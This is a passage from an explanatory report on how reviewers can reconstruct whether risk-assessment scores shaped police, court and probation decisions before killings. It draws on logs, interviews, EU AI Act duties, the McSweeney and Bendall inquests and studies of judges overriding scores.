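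Such figures don't show how rushed a person felt or whether the rush changed the decision. Reviewers also shouldn't collect every sign of hurry and call the result an explanation. Dekker criticises the Cali investigators for combining a remark about keeping the speed up with a four-second exchange ten minutes later, and using "hurry" to explain the crew's errors. Each remark had its own context, and a lot happened in between. In the police case, a reviewer could make the same mistake with the four waiting calls, the 40 seconds and the short phone call. A better approach would be to check whether the officer skipped anything she normally does.

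### Tracing an escalation, or the lack of one

The officer's 50-second call to the sergeant may have been an escalation, but the phone record shows only that the two phones were connected. The sergeant might have approved the release, or the officer might have asked when her shift ended. A reviewer should look for records of what the sergeant did next, such as a note in the duty log or a search for the man's name just after 22:24.

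Reviewers can also compare what the sender knew with what the recipient received. Joseph Brider murdered a woman in Christchurch 72 days after his release on parole, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Report released into management of ‘sadistic’ rapist who murdered Juliana Herrera*. Corrections had cancelled a referral to one provider because a bed might not be free in time. The Department of Corrections' *Corrections Statement Into The Independent Review Into Advice Provided To Parole Board* acknowledges the review's finding that the Parole Board would have benefited from being told this explicitly. The board's papers alone might not have shown that this information was missing.

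A decision not to escalate usually leaves no record, because software logs what people do. If someone considers calling a sergeant and decides against it, the file looks the same as if they had never considered it. Occasionally there is a trace, such as an unsent draft or an unanswered call, but a reviewer will mostly have to rely on indirect evidence.

The rules help show whether the absence of a call to the sergeant was unusual. At medium risk, the officer would have needed the sergeant's approval, so if she hadn't called, the missing approval would stand out. At low risk, not calling was normal. The duty roster can show whether there was anyone to call, and past cases can show how often officers called. If they phoned a sergeant in only three of the last hundred low-risk cases, the absence of a call reflects how the station works much more than anything particular to this officer.

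An agency could add a checkbox to the form asking whether the officer considered escalating the case. That would create a record, but officers in a hurry may soon tick it by habit. A free-text reason would be harder to fill in without thinking, but it takes time, and requiring one only when officers escalate may discourage them from escalating.

### Judges' written reasons

A judge's decision may not be much easier to reconstruct than a police officer's, even though judges often have to give reasons. In a Virginia case, for example, Christopher Drew Brooks pleaded guilty to statutory rape. The state's sentencing guidelines recommended 7 to 16 months in prison, and his score on a risk tool for sex offenders raised the upper limit to 24 months. The judge ordered him to serve 18 months.

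The 18-month sentence was within the guidelines only because the risk score had raised the top of the recommended range. This suggests that the judge relied on the score but doesn't prove it, since the guidelines don't bind judges and this one could have chosen 18 months without the score.

Brooks argued on appeal that the adjustment was unfair and violated his right to due process. Bumgardner (2004), writing for the Virginia Court of Appeals in *Christopher Drew Brooks v Commonwealth*, rejected the appeal. He noted that the trial judge had considered the guidelines and had remarked that each case "rises and falls on its own". Brooks's formal sentence, 10 years with most of it suspended, was within the 2 to 10 years the law allowed for the offence, which was enough to uphold it. The court did not need to decide how much the score had influenced the judge, so its ruling is not evidence for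 or against that influence.

*Brian David Luttrell v Commonwealth* (Benton, 2004), a second appeal decided three weeks later, quotes the statute on the guidelines. A Virginia judge must state that they have considered the guidelines, but has to explain the sentence in writing only if it falls outside them. The risk score widened the range to include Brooks's 18-month sentence, so the judge did not have to explain it. Judges therefore don't have to give written reasons for the sentences most likely to reflect reliance on the score, and the records may leave those reasons out. Luttrell also argued that the tool was unreliable, but the court did not examine the argument because the statute bars appeals over how a judge applies the guidelines.

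Under the statute, the completed worksheets stay in the court file, and the clerk sends the originals to the state's sentencing commission with the order and any explanation. A reviewer can therefore see the recommended range with and without the risk score, and compare Brooks's sentence with many others.

Longer sentencing notes narrow the possible explanations for a decision but may not show whether the judge relied on a risk score. Judge Stephen Bonnar's notes on Matu Reid run to eight pages, according to Times' *How mass shooter received home detention for violent attack*. Newstalk ZB reported that they record the probation officer's low rating, so the rating had reached the judge. But the NZ Herald quotes him telling Reid he didn't want to send "a young man like you, with a limited history, to prison", and age and criminal history are also the main inputs to ROC*ROI. He may have relied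 on the rating, or reached the same view from the same facts. New Zealand law also required him to impose the least restrictive appropriate sentence.

Judges write reasons to justify a decision to the parties and a higher court. Those reasons can be honest and legally sufficient without mentioning what first swayed the judge. If they cite the score, as the Spanish judge's reportedly did in the Escarramán case, that is good evidence that the judge read it and used it as a justification. If they don't mention the score, that is weaker evidence that the judge did not use it, especially where the law doesn't require judges to mention it.

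### What the EU's AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act will require better records for some risk tools, because it classes AI systems that assess the risk of offending or reoffending for law enforcement as "high-risk". But the act covers only software that meets its definition of an AI system, and many tools in this field are simple formulas that may not meet it.

The Dutch inspectors concluded that the OxRec is an AI system because its weights came from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners. They concluded that the STATIC-99R and two other tools for assessing sex offenders are not AI systems. Bijlsma and colleagues find the reasoning on the OxRec persuasive at first sight but not conclusive. In classical statistics, people choose the variables and how to combine them, and the calculation supplies only the weights. But computer scientists describe some equally simple methods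 as machine learning. Until a court or regulator settles the question, the legal duty to keep a log may depend on which tool the probation worker used.

For tools that qualify, the main duties are these:

- **Logging (Article 12):** The system must automatically record events that help to identify risks and monitor its operation. The act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, so it doesn't expressly require a reoffending tool to log who opened a result and when.
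- **Retention (Articles 19 and 26):** Suppliers and users must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
- **Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26):** The people overseeing the system need the training and authority to interpret its output, disregard it or override it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.
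- **Serious incidents (Article 73):** The supplier must report a death to the authorities once it suspects a causal link with the system, and within 10 days of learning of the incident. It must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation before it has informed them.

Keeping logs for the six-month minimum would have been enough for some of these cases. Reid's crime came less than four months after his sentence, and Mims's five days after the bail hearing. Six months would be too short for many others. Spain's Interior Ministry says some killings came more than a year after the first VioGén assessment, and the OxRec errors went back to 2018. Agencies that want to learn from such cases will have to keep logs for longer than the minimum, as far as data protection law allows.

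Under the incident rule, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to a death "directly or indirectly". If a court releases a man with a low score and he then kills someone, the system contributed only if the score affected the court's decision. Someone therefore has to judge within days whether the court relied on the score, before a review has collected the records. It helps that suspicion is enough to trigger a report, but it's unclear whether the killing counts as an incident at all if the score was accurate.

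These duties do not yet apply to reoffending tools. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Incident reporting depends on the same high-risk classification, so it probably won't apply until then either. Systems already in use when the duties begin are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, the original act gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make their existing systems comply, and the amendments appear to have kept that date. A Dutch or Spanish reviewer may therefore have to rely for several more years on whatever logs an agency has chosen to keep.

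## What officers, judges and supervisors can say afterwards

A reviewer has to ask people about what the logs don't cover. The officer in the invented police case can describe her unrecorded 50-second call to the sergeant, which she may remember well or badly. She can also say whether the word "low" on the screen changed her mind, but that is a question about cause, and people can answer such questions wrongly even when their memory is good and they are trying to be honest.

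### Going through the decision several times

Researchers who study how experienced people decide under pressure often use the critical decision method. Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor (1989), in *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge*, adapted it from the critical incident technique, a way of collecting accounts of real events that John Flanagan published in 1954. According to *Critical Decision Method* on Gary Klein's website, the method grew out of work with fireground commanders, who direct the crews at a fire. The interviewer takes the person through one incident several times, asking different questions on each pass, or "sweep", and handbooks usually describe four sweeps.

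On the first sweep, the interviewer settles on the incident. Researchers look for one in which the person's skill made a difference, but in a review the incident is already chosen. The interviewer asks the person for the whole story, listens without interrupting, and then tells it back for the person to correct.

The second sweep turns the story into a timeline with decision points, the moments when the person could reasonably have acted differently or came to see the situation in a new way. The officer might put one when the software returned "low". She might instead say that she made up her mind when the dispatcher announced four waiting calls, before she opened the form. That would be evidence that she did not rely on the score, provided she said it before anyone showed her the log.

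On the third sweep, the interviewer goes through each decision point in detail, asking what the officer could see and hear, what she was trying to achieve, what she expected to happen next and whether the case reminded her of another one. Questions about options need care, because Klein's fireground commanders said they rarely compared any. They recognised a familiar type of fire and did the first thing that seemed workable. An officer asked "Which options did you weigh?" may produce a list because the question implies she should have had one.

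The last sweep consists of "what if" questions, such as what she would have done if the result had been medium, or whether a new recruit would have read the screen differently. These questions come closest to asking about reliance, but they produce the weakest evidence of the four sweeps because her answers are predictions rather than memories.

Klein's website describes the method as one for non-routine events, which is an important limitation here. A big fire is memorable at the time, but a bail hearing or custody release usually becomes a critical incident only later, when somebody dies. If the decision was one of forty that morning, the judge may remember almost nothing about it and unknowingly describe what she normally does.

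### Helping people remember without telling them what to remember

The cognitive interview, which the psychologists Edward Geiselman and Ronald Fisher developed in the 1980s for police interviews with witnesses, is better suited to a faint memory. It originally had four techniques:

- The witness mentally returns to the scene, including its sounds and their own mood.
- They report everything, even details that seem trivial or incomplete.
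- They go through the events in a different order, for example backwards.
- They describe the scene from another person's position.

Fisher and Geiselman later added advice on running the conversation. The interviewer builds rapport, leaves long pauses, asks open questions and follows the witness's train of thought rather than a fixed list. Many interviewers don't ask witnesses to recount events from someone else's perspective, because it can encourage guessing. Leaving this out seems wise in a review of a risk score, where asking "What would the sergeant have seen?" could easily put an invented detail into the record.

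In an early test of the cognitive interview in 1985, Geiselman and colleagues showed 89 students films of simulated crimes, and experienced investigators interviewed them two days later. Students given cognitive interviews recalled about 41 correct details on average, compared with 29 for those given standard police interviews, and made roughly the same number of errors. Memon, Meissner and Fraser pooled 25 years of research on the method in 2010 and found a large increase in correct details and a small increase in wrong ones.

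Most of this research tested witnesses' memory of what they saw and heard. It supports using the cognitive interview to find out whether the banner was green, who was standing at the desk and what the sergeant said. It doesn't show that the technique helps people work out why they made a decision.

A few invented questions for the officer show how easily an interviewer can supply the answer.

| Question to avoid | Better question | Reason |
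|---|---|---|
| "Did you rely on the score?" | "Tell me everything from when you reached the custody desk until he left." | She may not mean the same thing by "rely", and an open account shows whether she mentions the score unprompted |
| "You saw that he was low risk, didn't you?" | "What, if anything, do you remember on the screen after you finished the form?" | The first version tells her what the screen showed |
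| "Why did you trust the software?" | "What did that result mean to you that night?" | "Why" assumes that she trusted it and invites a justification |
| "Didn't the knife worry you?" | "What did you know about him by then, and how did you know it?" | The first version gives the knife the importance it acquired later |
| "Would you have held him if the score had been right?" | "Before you opened the form, what did you expect to do with him?" | The first version has an obvious right answer, while the second asks for a memory |

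The order of questioning matters as much as the wording, because a person can't forget a log once she has read it. A sensible order would be:

1. Interview her as soon as possible, and before she discusses the case with the sergeant. Explain who will see the statement and what legal protection it has.
2. Ask for a free account of the whole evening, and don't mention the score.
3. Build the timeline with her. Have her sketch the screen and mark the point at which she made up her mind.
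4. Ask about the score, starting with whether she remembers one at all.
5. Put the "what if" questions, before telling her that the correct score would have been medium or high.
6. Show her the records one at a time, in the order of events, and ask what each brings back.
7. Let her correct the account, but keep the original version as well.

If the reviewer starts the interview with the logs, the officer's account will be tidier but will agree with them, so it will have little independent value. If she says without prompting that she called the sergeant before she saw the result, and the log later confirms it, the reviewer has some reason to trust her on points that no log covers. If the log contradicts her, she may have misremembered, so the reviewer should ask about the difference without treating it as a lie.

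Delay is the main practical obstacle. Lawyers may advise the people involved not to speak until a prosecution ends. A short account written the day after the incident and stored unread would preserve some of what they knew, though a court might still order its disclosure.

### Why reviewers often can't question the judge

A police officer or probation manager can usually be asked about a particular decision, but judges are a special case. The American rule against probing a decision-maker's mental processes is named after *United States v. Morgan*, a 1941 Supreme Court case about the secretary of agriculture, who had set the maximum rates that agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents' lawyers questioned him in court about how much of the record he had read and whom he had consulted. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that this should never have happened, because a court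 can't subject a judge to such scrutiny and should respect an administrator's deliberations in the same way.

The rule for officials has exceptions. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the US Supreme Court allowed such questioning on a strong showing of bad faith, and accepted that it may be the only option when an official has left no written findings. English law also protects judges from being compelled to give evidence about their judicial work, as the Court of Appeal held in *Warren v Warren* (1996).

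The rules that limit interviews with judges exist mainly to protect judicial independence. A judge who expects a hostile interview after every release that ends badly has a motive to detain people. The rules also protect the finality of rulings, since an appeal depends on the reasons a judge gave, not on what she remembers years later. The objection is that reviewers then have the least access to the person whose decision mattered most. They often have only a transcript and written reasons, which might not mention the score.

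These cases restrict what a court can force a judge to say. A judge may still choose to help a no-fault review, but American codes of conduct restrict public comment on pending cases, and a murder case can stay pending for years through trial and appeals. A judge may also worry that a frank answer will give the defence grounds for another appeal.

A reviewer can instead ask about the judge's general practice, such as when she reads the pretrial report and whether she looks at the recommendation before or after the criminal record. The judge in Málaga who told the BBC that she sometimes departs from VioGén was answering this sort of question. Such answers help a court redesign its paperwork, but they are weak evidence about a particular hearing. The prosecutor, the defence lawyer and the pretrial officer can add what they handed over, when, and what they said aloud, but none of them can say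 what the judge would have ordered with a different score.

### People's limited access to their own reasons

Even a judge who is free to answer might not know how a risk score affected the decision. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, makes the best-known case for doubting people's accounts of their own reasons. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and chose the best. Although the pairs were identical, 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and virtually all said no when the researchers asked whether it could have mattered.

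Nisbett and Wilson describe another study that is closer to a risk assessment. Participants read a file on a job applicant and rated her on qualities such as sympathy and intelligence. Different participants read different versions, so the researchers could measure how much each fact changed the ratings. For most of the qualities, participants' accounts of what had influenced them didn't match the measured effects. Their accounts did match the guesses of outsiders who had never seen the file and were only asked what would influence someone. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their judgements with a plausible theory, not by looking inward. A probation officer who says "I went by his criminal record" may be doing the same.

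Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the accuracy of a report depends on what people are asked and when. People can report quite accurately what they are thinking during a task or immediately afterwards. They do badly when asked about causes or about things they never paid attention to. The shoppers couldn't have reported the effect of position because they never thought about it.

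The two positions are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. A reviewer can reasonably trust a remembered thought, such as "I remember seeing the word 'low' and thinking, good, I can get back out there", more than an estimate of influence, such as "The score made up about a third of my decision", because the person probably never gave the score a specific weight. Ericsson and Simon's argument gives less support to memories reported long after a decision, and reviews usually take place months or years later.

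Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) tested whether people notice when they explain a choice they never made. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Participants noticed at once in only 13% of these trials, and including those who said afterwards that they had suspected something raised the total to no more than 26%. Many gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected, sometimes citing features that only that face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

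Releasing a suspect matters much more than choosing between two strangers' faces, and the officer who released the man would notice if someone told her that she had held him. She might miss an error in a smaller detail. If an interviewer says "So you marked him as medium because of the drinking", an officer who marked him as low, or who never thought about the drinking, may still give a fluent explanation. The interviewer should check each premise against the record before basing a question on it.

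### Knowing how the case ended

Everyone at the interview already knows that somebody died. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who didn't know the result gave a British victory about a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Fischhoff asked other participants to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, but it still influenced their answers. A chair's instruction to disregard the killing is therefore unlikely to have much effect on a panel.

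Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich tested 167 American federal magistrate judges for *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001). The judges read about a prisoner whom a court had penalised for a baseless lawsuit, were told one of three results of his appeal, and then said which result had been most likely beforehand. Averaged across the three groups, 57% picked the result they had been told. If knowing the result had made no difference, the average would have been about 33%. In 2011, however, the same researchers reported that knowing a search had turned up evidence made little difference to judges' rulings on whether police had grounds for it.

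Outcome bias, which differs slightly from hindsight bias, means judging a decision as worse because it ended badly, even when the odds are known. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) told students about a surgeon who went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated his thinking at about 0.9 on average when the patient survived and about zero when the patient died, although they had all the information the surgeon had. Those who were asked agreed that the outcome shouldn't count. Releasing a man with a correctly calculated 7% risk of violence will look like bad judgement to many people if he then attacks someone.

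Hindsight can distort the officer's account in either direction. She may come to believe she had doubts all along and so accuse herself of deferring to the software against her own judgement. Or she may decide that anyone would have trusted the score. The reviewer can't tell which has happened from how sincere the officer seems.

Better interviewing helps with some of these problems much more than others.

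| Distortion | What an interviewer can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Interview early and use the cognitive interview | Details that she never noticed |
| Suggestion by questions, logs or colleagues | Take free recall first, ask open questions and interview people separately | Press reports and conversations before the interview |
| Describing usual practice as if it were a memory | Ask "Do you remember that, or is it what normally happens?" | People can't always tell |
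| Hindsight bias | Ask for reasons why the case could have ended differently, and compare the answers with notes from before the incident | Most of the effect, at least where no such notes exist |
| Outcome bias in the reviewers | Very little, since it affects how they assess the answers | They could ask colleagues who don't know the outcome to rate the decision |
| Wrong theories about one's own reasons | Ask what she noticed and thought, not how much each factor counted | Influences that she was never aware of |
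| Choice blindness | Check the premise of every question | Confident explanations that no record can test |

People may never notice that they anchored on a score, so an officer who did can sincerely say that she used her own judgement. Investigators can avoid relying on her memory by replaying the case with other officers, but they would then be studying those officers' decisions rather than hers.

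### Jordan McSweeney: a rating that the officer later changed

Two English inquests provide examples of such testimony, though neither was mainly about an automated score. Both concerned "risk of serious harm", a category from low to very high that a probation worker assigns by judgement. The official *Risk of Serious Harm Guidance v3* distinguishes it from the risk of reconviction. Someone may be likely to reoffend but unlikely to cause serious harm if they do, or the reverse.

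Jordan McSweeney left prison on 17 June 2022 with a medium risk rating. In the early hours of 26 June he murdered Zara Aleena, 35, as she walked home in Ilford, east London. HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Independent serious further offence review of Jordan McSweeney* (2023) concluded that staff should have raised the rating to high in February 2021. The inquest ran from 3 to 26 June 2024, according to Garden Court Chambers' *Inquest into the death of Zara Aleena concludes failures across multiple agencies* (2024), so witnesses were describing decisions from two years earlier.

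At the inquest, the probation officer looked again at the evidence of McSweeney's past behaviour and said he now considered him high risk, The Independent reported in *Zara Aleena's murderer could have been recalled to prison earlier, inquest told*. He said that if McSweeney had been rated high risk, he would have pushed for an earlier recall to prison and asked for the emergency out-of-hours procedure.

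The officer was answering a coroner in public, about a man he knew to be a murderer, so he was unlikely to say "medium". But two documents written before the murder also support a high rating. In 2018 the writer of a court report recommended raising McSweeney to high if he committed another offence like carrying a weapon, and he later committed several in prison. The officer himself described the risk as high in the text of his report to the housing authorities, though the grades at the end were medium and low. He called this an oversight and said he had written the report mainly to generate a form for housing.

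The inspectorate's other work also offers some protection against hindsight. In 137 medium-risk cases sampled from London that same year, inspectors thought staff should have given a high rating in only 7%, so they evidently don't call every medium rating too low. None of these cases was picked because someone had died.

His claim that a high rating would have sped up the recall describes reliance on a colleague's risk category, not on a formula. Local practice supports this claim. Managers told the inspectors that staff usually gave medium-risk people on McSweeney's supervision scheme further chances to attend, because such people would normally "rock up" eventually. However, his seniors caused part of the delay for reasons other than the rating.

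| Date in June 2022 | What happened | What people said later |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | McSweeney misses his first appointment. His mother says he has passed out drunk | The inspectors could not interview the colleague who made the call |
| 20 | He misses another. The officer asks a senior colleague, who advises checking with police first | She or he knew little about the case, had little time, and saw no need yet to consult the head of service |
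| 22 | He misses a third. The officer mentions it to the head of service during a break, then sends a recall report to his line manager | The head of service considered this an informal chat. The officer took it as an instruction |
| 23 | The 24-hour limit for signing the report passes | The line manager said she had overlooked it. Six of her staff were away, and she had heard of the recall only in passing |
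| 24 | She signs. The report reaches a central team at 15:01, and the team revokes his licence about an hour later | |

The interviews are most useful here because they revealed that two people had left the same conversation with different ideas of what they had agreed. A log could show that the report sat unsigned for two days, but not this misunderstanding. An earlier internal review had stated that the line manager took part in the conversation, but HM Inspectorate of Probation interviewed those involved and found that she hadn't.

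The same manager could recall little about February 2021, when police had charged McSweeney with a serious assault (a jury later acquitted him). She thought it likely that a conversation about raising the risk "would have taken place", but no record of one exists. "Would have" describes normal practice and can't establish that anyone discussed McSweeney. Five other people were unavailable, three because they had left the service.

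The inspectorate correctly says that an earlier signature would have maximised the time for police to find McSweeney, but this doesn't establish how likely it was to prevent the murder. Nationally, half of recalled people are back in prison within three days of losing their licence. A signature on the 23rd would have given police roughly two and a half days, so on that figure an arrest in time was somewhat less likely than not. A recall begun on the 20th would have given them more than four days, which is enough in more than half of cases. McSweeney had no known address, which would have made him harder to find than most.

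### The score in McSweeney's file

After the sentencing in April 2022, a court probation officer completed an automated score, the Risk of Serious Recidivism (RSR), which uses a formula to estimate the chance of a proven, seriously harmful reoffence. The service has used the RSR since 2014. At this stage, the score was meant to help decide who would supervise McSweeney.

The inspectors interviewed the officer who completed the RSR. Their published review doesn't state the score or mention any question about how anyone interpreted it, but it does discuss the text that accompanied the score. To produce an RSR, the officer had to open a new record in OASys, the service's assessment system, and this copied in old and partly inaccurate information. Staff weren't expected to update that information at court, and the inspectors found that he had followed the procedure.

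The little evidence available suggests that the score had no great effect on who got the case. The senior officer who allocated it in June said they chose the probation officer because he had been working with McSweeney since December. But the score might have mattered elsewhere. A low score could have made a medium rating look safe to everyone who opened the file, while a high one might have led someone to ask why the two didn't match. OASys normally calculates other scores too, such as the chance of any reoffending, but the review mentions none of them.

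A reviewer could have closed much of this gap by asking people the inspectors were already interviewing what the RSR score was and who saw it besides the person who entered the data. The reviewer could also have asked whether anyone compared it with the medium rating, and what they took the difference to mean. The Independent's *Probation Service and Met must improve after Zara Aleena murder, says coroner* reports that the coroner's later concerns included a poor understanding of risk assessment in the service. The answers to these questions would have shown whether that poor understanding extended to the score.

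### Damien Bendall: what "can't say definitively" means

In June 2021 Damien Bendall received a suspended sentence for arson, with a curfew at the home of his partner, Terri Harris, in Derbyshire. That September he murdered Harris, her children John Paul and Lacey Bennett, and Lacey's friend Connie Gent. The probation officer who wrote the pre-sentence report had rated him a medium risk to the public and a low risk to partners and children.

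The Independent's *Probation officer does not recall seeing claims against killer, inquests told* covers the officer's evidence in October 2023. The coroner asked whether her report would have been different if she had known about earlier allegations, including violence against a former partner. She answered that hindsight was a wonderful thing and that, with all the time in the world, she couldn't "say definitively" that she would have reached another conclusion. In the same answer she said the information "probably would have changed my report". She could also imagine it would have affected her recommendation of a curfew.

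The two parts of this answer are compatible, though the start makes her sound stubborn when quoted alone and the end sounds like an admission. The coroner had asked about information, but she began by talking about time. More time would have helped only if she had used it to read the older records. A careful interviewer would have asked separately whether she would have read them, whether they would have changed the rating, and whether a different rating would have changed the recommendation. An honest witness would be reluctant to be definite about a decision she never made, and this reluctance is not evidence that the rating would have stayed the same.

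Other parts of her account are easier to test. She said she wouldn't have had the capacity to scroll back through earlier assessments. A lawyer for two of the bereaved parents said that eleven previous reports had rated Bendall a high risk, and she accepted that she hadn't read them. She also agreed, on reflection, that he should have been rated high risk. She had ticked a box to say that safeguarding checks were complete when they weren't.

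The coroner had the officer's other reports, which were better evidence than her recollection. Nieto (2023), in *Terri Harris, John-Paul Bennett, Lacey Bennett and Connie Gent*, noted that in other reports, some of them reviewed before she submitted Bendall's, the officer had also stated that checks had taken place without evidence that they had. This makes an isolated slip unlikely. To tell whether the cause was a personal habit or a workload that made the checks impossible, a reviewer would need her colleagues' reports from the same months. Nieto also blamed the forms, including misleading drop-down boxes in OASys, and a failure to record the allegations where later staff would see them.

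Claims about what the court would have done differ in strength. The inspectorate wrote in its review, as quoted by The Justice Gap, a law magazine, that with correct ratings the court "may not" have sent Bendall to live at Harris's address. Nieto thought the court would have been unlikely to impose a curfew if the report hadn't misled it about the checks. They were answering different questions, since the inspectorate was considering correct ratings and Nieto a truthful report. In these passages, neither bases the conclusion on anything the judge said afterwards.

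In HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Independent serious further offence review of Damien Bendall*, Chief Inspector Justin Russell said that managers and practitioners later took the court report's assessment "as a given" and missed several chances to change it. A higher rating would have brought Bendall more experienced supervisors. People can evidently defer to a colleague's rating as they might to a computer's, so a review that finds deference to a score shouldn't assume that the software caused it.

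Bendall's file probably contained an automated score, because the service was using the RSR to allocate cases in 2021, but this is less certain than in McSweeney's case. Russell's statement and Nieto's report don't mention one. The government's action plan, HMPPS's *A Response to: Independent Review of the Case of Damien Bendall* (2023), lists sixteen recommendations to the prison and probation service, none of which concerns an actuarial score. The Independent's account of the officer's evidence doesn't include a question about one either. If a score existed, the most useful thing to request would be the record of who opened it and when. The officer didn't read eleven earlier reports, so she may not have looked at the score either, and by October 2023 she could hardly have been expected to remember whether she had.

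## How often deployed scores are followed or overridden

A reviewer who can't tell from the records or witnesses whether a score changed a decision may still want to know how often such scores do. Researchers have studied this in several American courts, mostly with thousands of cases. Some of their figures are agreement rates, the share of decisions that match the score or recommendation. Others are estimates of how much decisions differ because people saw a score, or saw one score instead of another. A list of scores and decisions is enough to calculate an agreement rate, but estimating an effect requires comparing those decisions with ones in similar cases where the score was missing or different.

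### Kentucky: a change that faded

In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment at bail. Megan Stevenson studied the effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using more than a million criminal cases. According to The Intercept's coverage of her study, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law. The share who got out of jail before trial rose only a little, presumably because many of those no longer required to post bail would have managed to pay it.

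By the start of 2016, more than half of the initial rise had disappeared. Judges "were going back to their prior ways", Stevenson told The Intercept. A judge who relied on a score in 2011 might have ignored the same score five years later, so a reviewer should look for figures from around the date of the decision.

The recommendation may affect a judge's decision separately from the prediction. Between 2011 and 2013, the recommendations given to Kentucky's judges changed while the predictions stayed the same. The economist Alex Albright used this change to show that the recommendations had their own effect on bail decisions. A reviewer asking what a judge would have done with a different score therefore needs to know what the local rule would have recommended for that score.

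### Virginia: advice that judges followed less than half the time

Virginia built its risk scores into its sentencing guidelines. For many people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences, a probation officer or prosecutor fills in a worksheet. If the score is low enough, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommends an alternative to the usual jail or prison term. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) focused on the years around the tool's statewide launch in 2002 and found that judges followed the recommendation in 44% of cases.

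The tool probably had more influence than that figure alone suggests. Stevenson and Doleac compared people who scored just below the cutoff with people who scored just above it, a method economists call a regression discontinuity design. The two groups were alike in age, race, recent convictions and recommended sentence, so a sudden difference in their punishments probably came from the ticked box. People who narrowly qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. This evidence is convincing for people near the cutoff, but it can't show how the score affected everyone else.

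The same method is relevant to the case of Christopher Drew Brooks, whose score on Virginia's sex-offence tool had raised the top of his guideline range by half. People just above the cutoff for that increase received sentences about 34% longer than people just below it, which makes it more likely that the score lengthened Brooks's sentence. But the figure is an average over many judges, and Brooks's judge may have ignored the score.

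The tool for nonviolent offenders could only recommend leniency, yet the overall share of these offenders who went to jail or prison didn't fall. Stevenson and Doleac infer that judges became harsher with those it didn't recommend for leniency. So even if a form under review has no recommendation on it, it may have influenced the judge.

In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan (2020) examined the year to mid-2016, by which time Virginia had revised the tool. Of 3,396 people rated low risk, 42% received an alternative sentence, as did 23% of the people rated higher risk, for whom the tool had not recommended one. Almost half of the low-risk people who received an alternative went to a local jail instead of a state prison, so counting only community sentences as following the advice would give a much lower rate.

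Stevenson and Doleac found that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. The agreement rate shows little sign of this decline, since it was about half from 2005 to 2010, according to state figures that Garrett and Monahan cite.

### Overrides in a mid-Atlantic city

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's own tool gives scores from 1 to 6, and a 6 for new criminal activity always produces a recommendation to detain. Judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

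Judges released 88% of the people the tool recommended for release and 54% of the rest, a gap of 34 percentage points. But the release rate fell by only about 14 points where the score rises from 5 to 6 and the recommendation changes. Much of the remaining gap presumably reflects high scorers' longer records and more serious charges, which would have led judges to detain more of them anyway.

Angelova and colleagues also tested whether judges' overrides improved on the tool's choices. This is hard to measure because no one can observe what a detained person would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the people whom lenient judges released provide evidence about those whom stricter judges detained. The researchers used this to estimate how often people would have missed court or been rearrested if the tool had chosen whom to release. They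 kept each judge's number of releases the same, so that a strict judge wouldn't look accurate merely for detaining more people.

On this measure, 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by overriding it at random. The other 10% did better. Both groups overrode the tool about equally often and in similar-looking cases, so a judge's override rate doesn't show whether her overrides were wise. The researchers also warn that their estimates are generally too imprecise to identify how well any individual judge performed, so a review can't assume the judge in its case was among the 90%.

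### A randomised trial in Dane County

The most direct way to measure a score's effect is to withhold it in some cases at random. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a trial that began in 2017 gave judges the PSA in about half of cases, chosen by case number. Kosuke Imai and colleagues analysed the first arrests of nearly 1,900 people in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (2023). Providing the PSA had little overall effect on judges' decisions or on what people did after release. It may have made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men, but the researchers treat this evidence as only suggestive.

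Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues later used the trial to test whether the PSA made decisions about cash bail more accurate. They found that it did not, and that automatically following the PSA would have given worse results than leaving the decision to the judge. This is nearly the opposite of the finding in the mid-Atlantic city. The tools, judges and methods all differed, so a reviewer shouldn't assume either result holds in a third court without checking the local data.

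A small average effect can also hide larger effects that cancel out, as would happen if the PSA moved as many decisions towards cash bail as towards release. A judge who sees the PSA in every other case may learn from it and apply the lesson in the cases without it, which would make the measured effect smaller than the true effect.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude in their review that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Most of their evidence is American. Even if the average effect is modest, a score could still have decided the outcome in a minority of cases, and one of those cases may be followed by a death.

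### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

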